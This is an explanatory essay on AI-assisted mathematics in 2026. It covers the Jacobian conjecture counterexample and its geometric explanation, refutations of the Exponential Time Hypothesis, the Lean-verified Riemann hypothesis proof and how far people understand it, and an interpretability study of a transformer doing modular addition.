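The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts could sometimes use them, but nobody could write one down as a rule. In July 2026 mathematicians had almost the opposite problem with three formulas that an AI system had helped to find. Anyone could write the formulas down and check them, but they came with no explanation of why they worked. Mathematicians had a good explanation within about two days.

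### Reversible near every point

The formulas describe a polynomial map, which takes the coordinates of a point and calculates the coordinates of a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture is that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere.

For maps in general, the answer is no. Wrapping an endless line around a circle keeps neighbouring points apart, but points exactly one turn apart land on the same spot, so no one can tell from the spot alone which point it came from. According to the conjecture, polynomial maps that keep neighbouring points apart never send two points to the same spot.

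To test whether a map can be undone near a point, mathematicians calculate how fast each output changes with each input. With three inputs and three outputs, this gives a grid of nine numbers. They use the grid to calculate a single number, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small volumes around the point and is negative if the map also mirrors them. If the determinant is zero, the map crushes or folds space there. The conjecture is usually stated for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, so a polynomial map can be undone near every point exactly when its determinant is a nonzero constant.

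Maps that meet this condition are easy to find. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) can be undone by subtracting *y*². Maps that merge points are also easy to find. Squaring merges 2 and −2, but it fails the condition because its rate of change is zero at 0. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the hard part was finding a map that meets the condition and also merges points. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to all dimensions in 1939. The famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who published proofs that contained subtle errors.

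### Three formulas in a social media post

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. As Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, recounts, Alpöge is a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and found it using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

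*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

It sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check, because almost every term is zero. For the second, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, and the formulas give:

*F*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*F*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

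*F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point works in the same way with some signs reversed. So the map cannot be undone.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easiest to see where *x* = 0, because the grid of rates of change is then mostly empty:

| | Change with *x* | Change with *y* | Change with *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F*₁ | 3*yz* + 7*y*³ | 8*y* | 1 |
| *F*₂ | 3*z* + 12*y*² | 1 | 0 |
| *F*₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

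A determinant adds and subtracts products of entries, each product using one entry from each row and each column. Here the only nonzero product is 1 × 1 × 2, which is subtracted, so the determinant is −2 for any *y* and *z*. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) none of the nine entries is zero, and the determinant is still −2. The calculation for general *x*, *y* and *z* takes about a page of algebra, and everything except −2 cancels.

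Machine-checked versions of the counterexample appeared almost at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 20 July 2026) verifies the map in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, and extends it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

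### More than a thousand coincidences

Checking the map does not explain it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the construction looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way.

The most complicated of the three formulas has degree seven, meaning that its highest-degree term multiplies seven variables together, counting repeats. Taking a rate of change lowers the degree by one, so the determinant of the rates of change of three such formulas can have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post gives 1,299, which is a slip.) The unknowns are the coefficients of the three formulas, 120 for each polynomial of degree seven, or 360 in total. The actual formulas have degrees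 seven, six and four, which reduces the problem to 679 equations in 239 unknowns, still far more equations than anyone could expect to satisfy by luck.

Such counts can mislead, though. The map that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x* + *y*⁷, *y*, *z*) also has degree seven and satisfies all 1,329 equations, simply because it only slides points in the *x*-direction. When many equations hold at once, a single reason often explains them all. Mathematicians wanted to find that reason for Alpöge's map.

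### Multiplying two polynomials

Tao published a reconstruction on 21 July. He called it a "digestion" exercise, his word for turning a correct result into one that people understand and can use. He aimed to retell the geometric explanations of the map already in circulation with as little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) reports that Andy Jiang posted the main geometric idea in a comment on X on 20 July, and that David Speyer and Daniel Litt also posted explanations that day.

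The reconstruction starts with ordinary multiplication. Take a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in two variables, *s* and *t*:

*L* = *as* + *bt*

*Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*²

Their product is a cubic polynomial:

*LQ* = *ac* *s*³ + (*ad* + *bc*) *s*²*t* + (*ae* + *bd*) *st*² + *be* *t*³

Multiplication is therefore a polynomial map that turns five numbers (*a* to *e*) into four. Tao then reduces it to a map with three inputs and three outputs.

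A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as *L*, with the product of the other two as *Q*, so this map sends three different pairs to the same cubic.

It also merges points in a less useful way, because doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged. Those pairs can be as close together as you like, so the map cannot yet be undone even locally. Tao removes this freedom with the resultant, a number that is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* have a root in common:

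Res(*L*, *Q*) = *a*²*e* − *abd* + *cb*²

Multiplying *L* by a number and dividing *Q* by the same number multiplies the resultant by that number. Requiring the resultant to equal 1 therefore picks out one pair from each family of pairs related by this scaling.

The same requirement makes the map reversible near every point. Since the resultant is not zero, the root of *L* is different from both roots of *Q*. A slight change in the cubic moves its three roots only slightly, so it stays clear which one belongs to *L*. Someone who knows the product and roughly which *L* and *Q* it came from can therefore recover them exactly, but the product alone leaves three possible pairs.

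### Cutting down to three dimensions

There are now four dimensions on each side, but the four-dimensional set of allowed pairs is not ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao gets around this by taking a slice. He keeps only the pairs whose product has 1 as the coefficient of *s*²*t*, which leaves three coefficients free. The slice is the set of all (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*) that satisfy two equations:

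*a*²*e* − *abd* + *cb*² = 1

*ad* + *bc* = 1

The map on this slice still sends sets of three points to a single point, and it can still be undone near every point. To get a counterexample, one has to show that the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, meaning that polynomials can convert its points into three free coordinates and back.

If *a* is not zero, the second equation gives *d* and the first then gives *e*:

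*d* = (1 − *bc*)/*a*

*e* = (1 + *abd* − *cb*²)/*a*²

For each such value of *a*, the numbers *b* and *c* are free, so the solutions form a plane. If *a* is zero, the equations become *cb*² = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* and *c* must both equal 1, while *d* and *e* can be anything. This gives another plane. So the slice, like ordinary space, is a stack of planes, one for each value of *a*.

The remaining difficulty is that the formulas for *d* and *e* divide by *a* and break down at *a* = 0. Near that plane *b* must be close to 1, so Tao writes it as 1 plus *a* times a new coordinate, *y*. For *e* to stay finite, *c* must then be 1 − (3/2)*ay* plus some multiple of *a*², and that multiple supplies the last coordinate. With the coordinates named as in Alpöge's map, the result is:

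*a* = *x*

*b* = 1 + *xy*

*c* = 1 − (3/2)*xy* − (1/2)*x*²*z*

*d* = (1/2)[*y*(1 + 3*xy*) + *x*(1 + *xy*)*z*]

*e* = (1 + *xy*)²*z* + *y*²(4 + 3*xy*)

All the divisions by *a* have disappeared. The inverse map is also polynomial, with *x* = *a*, *y* = 2*bd* − *ae* and *z* = 9*e* − 4*d*² − 12*bd*² − 2*ce* − 6*bce*. So the slice is ordinary space.

Alpöge's three formulas are the free coefficients of the product, two of them doubled: *F*₁ = *be*, *F*₂ = 2(*ae* + *bd*) and *F*₃ = 2*ac*. This also explains the three merged points, which are the three ways of splitting one cubic, *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which factors as *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2).

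| Point (*x*, *y*, *z*) | *L* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | (*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *t*(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(*s* + *t*/2) | −*t*(*s* − *t*/2) |

The 1,329 equations now have a single explanation. The map can be undone near every point, so its Jacobian determinant is never zero, and a polynomial over the complex numbers that is never zero is constant.

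This is a short, exact translation of Alpöge's map into polynomial multiplication, which readers already know. Beltrami's disc similarly translated Lobachevsky's geometry into familiar terms, but geometers waited about forty years for it.

### The step Tao could not explain

The reconstruction did not fully explain one fact. Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of slice, depending on whether the three roots of the condition that defines the slice are all different, exactly two equal, or all equal. Only the kind with exactly two equal roots is ordinary space. Tao could verify this with the calculation above but did not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

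Van Dobben de Bruyn gave an explanation in blog posts and a preprint between 22 and 24 July, and again in the August paper. The perfect cubes, such as (*s* + 2*t*)³, form a curve in the space of all cubics. Each choice of slice corresponds to a flat surface that meets this curve three times, counting repeats. The slice is ordinary space exactly when the surface touches the curve at one point and crosses it at another.

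Van Dobben de Bruyn derives this from a more general theorem. The pairs (*L*, *Q*) fall into layers according to the root of *L*. In each layer, the construction removes two lines from a plane, one where *L* and *Q* share a root and one that comes from the flat surface. The points that remain across all the layers form ordinary space only if the two lines coincide in exactly one layer. If the surface touches the curve, this happens at the point of contact. The theorem explains why the middle kind of slice works and why the others fail, which many of the online explanations had not addressed.

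Other people were already using the idea. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Gallagher had published an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July. On 23 July Speyer explained that family using the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents can pass through the same point, so a map that follows the tangents can send several points to it. Gao extended the method to every dimension above two, with as many points as desired sent to the same point. In September Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). By November *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) had proved theorems about all possible counterexamples, taking the facts about Alpöge's map as established.

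### A longer proof, simplified in days

The other AI result was a proof rather than a set of formulas. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "*A* is true, or *B* is false, or *C* is true". Trying every choice of values takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which better methods could only reduce the exponent to some fixed fraction of *n*.

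In late October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation found by its AI, and Anthropic followed with one of its own. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, describes both. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction multiplying *n* eventually falls below any fixed value, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, it is 1/2 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

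Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's version first turns 3-SAT into a sum over a network in which every node is linked to every other node. Each link carries a string of bits, and the nodes at its two ends must agree on that string. The algorithm replaces groups of these agreement tests with sums and differences of terms that are easier to calculate, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each extra level squares the number of nodes needed and divides the running time's exponent per bit by about √2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to one over the square root of the logarithm of the number of nodes, which is where the √(log *n*) comes from. This also makes the algorithm useless in practice, because cutting the exponent per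 bit to a tenth requires raising the number of nodes to the hundredth power. Majdoddin estimates that, even after improvements, the proved bound for general 3-SAT beats existing methods only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

This refutation came with a full derivation, and OpenAI's also came with a version in Lean, another language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. People then simplified the proof. Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted an easier version, accepting a somewhat slower algorithm in exchange for a clearer argument. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's to understand the result. About a month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof that needs no outside results. By then a blogger with a doctorate in physics had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of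 the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

Researchers also had to replace the hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) say that hundreds if not thousands of published results had relied on it. They propose using an older, weaker assumption from 1990 instead, and show that it supports the usual kind of argument. This assumption rules out algorithms whose running time is exponential in *n* to some power below 1, and the new algorithms are much slower than that.

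### How much of the explaining people did

AI helped with much but not all of this work. According to van Dobben de Bruyn, Jiang used AI to find the first geometric explanation of Alpöge's map. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm some of the calculations. Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI for the August paper or the July posts that led to it.

The later work on 3-SAT was similarly mixed. Mazor and Pass, quoted by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and formalise their sketches, but that the main ideas behind the constructions are theirs. Majdoddin chose the research questions and had Claude models develop the proofs and draft the text. Fortnow does not say whether O'Donnell or Kintali used AI. So people understood these results very quickly, but much of the speed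 came from tools that Beltrami and Heisenberg did not have. This matters little if the question is whether people end up understanding, since a person who follows Tao's steps understands the map however Tao found them.

These cases support a limited version of the precedent argument, that a result can arrive without a derivation and people can supply one within days if the object is small and connects to theory they already know. Alpöge's map met both conditions, since it fits in one post, and factoring cubics, resultants and tangent lines were standard mathematics long before 2026. The choice of theory mattered too. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain a version of the map from a scaling symmetry and two simple conditions. They explained which combinations of variables appear in the formulas but not their coefficients, whereas every coefficient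 in Alpöge's map follows from multiplying *L* by *Q*.

The 3-SAT proofs were longer, but they included their own derivations and researchers could shorten them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November is a harder test, because people checked it in a day but do not yet understand it.

Tao's derivation does not show how the model found the map. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. However, Monash Lens reported that week that the prompts and the model's output were not public. The model may have found the map by multiplying polynomials, as Tao did, or by a method nobody has thought of.

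## The Riemann proof: checked in a day, not yet understood

Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a social media post. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he released four months later, on 20 November 2026, fills 175,187 files. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, without a paper to explain the argument. Lean's users and developers confirmed the next day that the proof was correct, but mathematicians are still trying to understand it.

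Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 in this case. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Mathematicians can now use those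 results without that condition, whether or not they understand the proof.

### How Lean can certify what nobody follows

A Lean proof starts from axioms and proceeds by small logical steps of a few fixed kinds. One kind lets you conclude "*B*" from "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*". A program called the kernel checks that each step follows a permitted rule. This check doesn't depend on why anyone chose the step. Similarly, you can check that a million-step route through a maze never crosses a wall without learning how anyone knew where to turn.

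The Lean check could still have missed something. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than a doctored one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

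The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions satisfactorily. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the one in Mathlib. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of these kernels have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. One kernel took 28 minutes and another just over three, though on machines with 64 or more processor threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

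Only the first question needs human judgement. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes one line: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis about a family of similar functions, and wrote its formal statements himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all the statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros whose real part is not 1/2, so writing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would have made the claim false. People therefore had to understand about twenty lines and could leave the other 17 million to the machines.

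Another, human-readable proof of the hypothesis appeared on the same day as the correct but unreadable one. Torres recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the manuscript. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had written to Vakil about problems in it.

### A joke about 250,000 pages

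The announcement made the proof sound even longer than it was. Alpöge explained the lack of a paper by mentioning written versions of more than 250,000 pages, and many people repeated the number. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), says that he then explained on X that the figure was a joke he had expected mathematicians to get, and apologised. Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), a summary of an article in the French magazine Numerama, adds that he admitted the code was full of rubbish, pointed out that it compiles, and did not withdraw the proof.

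So there is no reliable figure for the length of a proper written version. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, estimates that a shortened version of the code corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages. But Jay gets this number by scaling down the 250,000-page figure, which was a joke, so the estimate isn't reliable either.

The code was far longer than necessary. Volunteers first tried deleting everything that the final theorems did not use, but according to Jay, this removed only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a complete rewrite. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes two editions of the rewrite, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University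 of Waterloo, ran the compact edition through six kernels, which all accepted it.

The proof had shrunk by more than 99.5 percent in five days. At one line a second for eight hours a day, the original would take about 600 days to read, and the compact edition less than three. Nobody would understand much at that speed, but length is no longer the main obstacle to understanding the proof. The shortest version isn't the clearest either, since the edition meant for human readers is four times as long.

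### The argument in outline

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the argument into fourteen components and condenses it into three steps. The steps concern a weighted count of the primes and their powers. Every power of a prime *p*, including *p* itself, has weight log *p*, so 2, 4 and 8 all have weight log 2. Numbers that are not prime powers, such as 6, have weight 0. For any number *y*, one multiplies the weight of each *n* up to *y* by (*y*/*n* − 1), adds up the results, and subtracts the expected total, *y* log *y* − 1.577*y*.

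When *y* is 10, the sum is 9.11 and the expected total is 7.25, which leaves a remainder of 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the remainder can differ from 1.84 by at most about 0.046 times the square root of *y*, which is 0.15 here. The actual difference is 0.02.

The first step of the proof sets an upper limit, only slightly higher than the square root of *y*, on certain combinations of such remainders. The limit holds throughout long stretches of arbitrarily large numbers.

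The second step uses this limit to rule out zeros with a real part above 1/2. Each zero adds a wave to the remainder, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave that grows like *y*⁰·⁷. When *y* is a trillion, *y*⁰·⁷ is about 250 million, while the square root of *y* is a million. Because the wave rises as well as falls, an upper limit on the remainder is enough to exclude this zero.

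The third step uses the fact that these zeros come in pairs whose real parts are equally far from 1/2, on opposite sides. A zero with real part 0.3 would imply another with real part 0.7, so ruling out zeros to the right of 1/2 also rules out zeros to the left.

The atlas describes the second and third steps as well understood and the first as the difficult one. Rubinstein had trouble with the same step when he tried to write the proof out for human readers. His draft guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright.

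Lean does not check guides like this one, which Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. Torres cites an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written version published with it. A well-written explanation of the Riemann proof could likewise describe an argument that differs from the one in the code. The theorem would still be true, so no one would notice the mismatch until an expert compared the two.

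Many experts want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

### Old parts in a new arrangement

A proof can be hard to understand because it is long or because its ideas are strange, and only strange ideas would be evidence of alien concepts. The hard first step of the Riemann proof uses theta lifts, Galois representations, and bounds of a type that goes back to the mathematician Kenkichi Iwasawa. These subjects are difficult, but they all have textbooks and specialists. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw most of the number theory of the last fifty years in the argument, and that Terence Tao, on a first look, saw much of the Langlands program,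 the conjectures and theorems that connect number theory with the study of symmetry.

The overall strategy also has a human precedent. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove some cases of a related statement about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

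Repeated zeros are awkward to carry over to the original hypothesis, because mathematicians detect them by differentiating and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift handles one more repeat. The proof chains together a surprisingly large number of lifts, about √*x* for a sum up to *x*, or a million when *x* is a trillion. Using such a long chain may well be a new idea, but a number theorist can describe it in a sentence.

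In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and measured how widely each proof ranged. AI had found two of the proofs and people the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof ranked as the broadest of the five. Its steps were as spread out as if they had been divided equally among 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between steps connected different fields.

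These numbers are rough, because Zador assigned steps to fields using little more than the names of files and results. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* also sorts the files by field, and its automatic labels agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. Some of the breadth may also come from writing the proof in Lean. Jay reports that the final argument accounts for 6.6 percent of the original code, and that the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them standard theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A journal article would have cited those theories instead of building them.

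Still, the evidence so far suggests that the proof combines known mathematics on a very large scale. Zador recalls that in March Tao had expected a problem like this to need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, it did not need a new kind of mathematics. If that holds up, the Riemann proof is a hard test of how much people can absorb, but it doesn't test whether they can absorb alien concepts. Someone would have to fully understand the first step to be sure.

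### Euclid, proved again by machines

AI-written proofs may also be hard to read because of how AI systems construct them. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), using the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove each proposition three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove each one once. For each proof, they gave the model only the statement, the definitions and basic assumptions, and the earlier propositions, and required it to list everything it used. They then compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

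Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items on both by the number of items on either. If Heath cites *A*, *B* and *C*, and a model cites *B*, *C*, *D* and *E*, they share two items out of five, which gives 0.4. The three Opus runs had an average overlap of about 0.68 with one another but 0.37 with Heath. About 40 percent of the AI citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

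Three runs of the same model should resemble one another, but the other two models were also closer to Opus than to Heath overall. Two proofs can also cite different items and still make the same argument. About 68 percent of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as Heath's text but cited it in finer or coarser detail, often by mentioning an assumption that Heath leaves unsaid. Another 5 percent cited exactly the same items as Heath, and only 27 percent took a different route. Some of the gap probably comes from the instructions, since the models were told to record everything they used and Euclid was not.

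The newer models showed no consistent trend either. Fable took a different route in 7 percent of its proofs and GPT-6 Astra in 35 percent. But different routes were more common for harder propositions. The share of Opus proofs that took one rose from 10 percent for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69 percent for those with the longest. Euclid's longest proofs are very short compared with the Riemann proof, so it would be rash to extend the trend that far. If it does continue, proofs at the frontier of mathematics will often follow a route that no person would have chosen, even when every step is familiar.

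### Five stages and the queues between them

In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao asks what mathematicians want when they try to solve problems. Aiming for as many solutions as possible rewards wrong ones, so the goal must also require that somebody check them. Even then, nobody may be able to read them. Tao revises the goal several times in this way and arrives at five stages.

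| Stage | What happens | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Finished |
| Verification | People or programs confirm that it is correct | Finished in a day |
| Exposition | Someone explains it in a form that others can read | Drafts and outlines |
| Publication | Referees assess it, and other mathematicians digest and accept it | Still to come |
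| Canonicalization | It gets its best proof and enters the textbooks | Still to come |

Tao expects backlogs because AI does not speed up all the stages equally. It helps most with finding and checking proofs. It is less good at explaining them, and often spends too long on trivial steps and too little on new ones. Tao thinks this will improve, but he also sees a risk in polished writing. When people write up a proof, they tend to slow down and apologise where they found it hard, which shows readers where to pay attention. Without these signs, a proof can be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read.

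The last two stages depend on people. Referees are volunteers with little time, and mathematicians need years of discussion to agree on the right form for a theory. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI can help least. If only the early stages speed up, unfinished work will pile up before the later ones.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of new results. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, gives the number as 377 and adds that most came from a single prompt. Verification was still incomplete in mid-November, when Buzzard noted that many of the results had not yet gone through the tests that catch doctored statements and kernel bugs. The Riemann proof had dozens of volunteers within hours because it settled the most famous problem in mathematics, but few people will give up a weekend to check a less famous result.

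Mathematics had backlogs like this before AI. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, points out that many good papers have never been cited, and that editors often struggle to find a single referee even for excellent work. Tao hopes that some of the prestige of finding proofs will pass to the people who check and digest them. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, replies that checking a flood of machine-written papers sounds boring, and that mathematicians understand an argument best when they have written it themselves. Sanderson (2026), in a guest post on Tao's blog, proposes that universities reward a new and compelling explanation of a result much as they have rewarded new proofs. That might shorten the backlog, although somebody would still have to judge which explanations deserve credit.

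### Does it count as a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can understand them and pass them on. Someone who understands a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anybody's word. Ordinary proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, but they still work because readers who understand the ideas can repair them, whereas a formal proof doesn't need such readers. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that mathematicians should reconsider whether formal proof is the ideal.

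Defenders of the Lean proof could answer that anyone with a large enough computer can check it. But a person who does so has to trust the software and the people who wrote it, and learns only that the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians already trust one another for tools from outside their own fields. Relying on six independent kernels is arguably safer than relying on one tired referee, but the kernels cannot give mathematicians an idea to use on the next problem.

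Other mathematicians expect the ideas to become clear in time. The Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to the work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof to take years, and that the number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have already discussed what the ideas could lead to. It seems too early to call the triumph empty. Within a week there was a rewrite less than a hundredth as long as the original, an outline that a mathematics student could mostly follow, and a short list of the claims that contain the difficulty. However, AI did much of that work too, and shortening the proof doesn't mean that anyone understands it.

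In terms of the four grades, people have checked the proof by machine and can use the theorem. They can explain parts of the argument, but nobody can yet teach the whole of it. The proof also shows that a complete derivation can still be of little help. The Lean code derives the conclusion from the axioms without gaps, but a sceptic who wants to follow the argument needs a version short enough to read, with explanations along the way.

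### Fifteen thousand pages by hand

Mathematicians had produced proofs too large for one person long before AI. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof of this classification takes up about 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and would take about four years to read at ten pages a day.

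The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was also less secure than the Riemann proof. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Lean would not have accepted a proof with that gap. Mathematicians in many fields used the theorem without having read most of the proof. Canonicalization was slow, with a few specialists working for decades on a shorter and more orderly version.

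The main difference is that every page of the classification had an author who understood it while writing it. No single person had to understand the whole proof, because a hundred people each understood part of it and could ask one another questions. Mathematicians could come to understand the Riemann proof in the same way, with different specialists able to explain different parts. Many of those specialists already exist, since so much of the proof is established number theory, but the new connections between the fields still need someone who can explain them.

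## Concepts read out of neural networks

The Lean code for the Riemann proof at least contains every step of the argument. A concept inside a neural network is only a pattern of activations, and researchers have to write its statement themselves. For one small network, they reduced that statement to a single line.

### Addition on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 plus 70 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon memorised those but got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly, so it must have found a method.

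The network in effect puts each number on a dial with 113 places, moving *k* places for every unit. If *k* is 14, the number 60 moves 840 places, which is seven full turns plus 49, so it ends up at place 49. The number 70 ends up at place 76. Adding the two positions gives 125, which is one full turn plus 12. The number 17, which is the remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113, also ends up at place 12.

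The network represents each position by a sine and a cosine, and combines positions with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then gives every candidate answer *c* to the question *a* + *b* a score:

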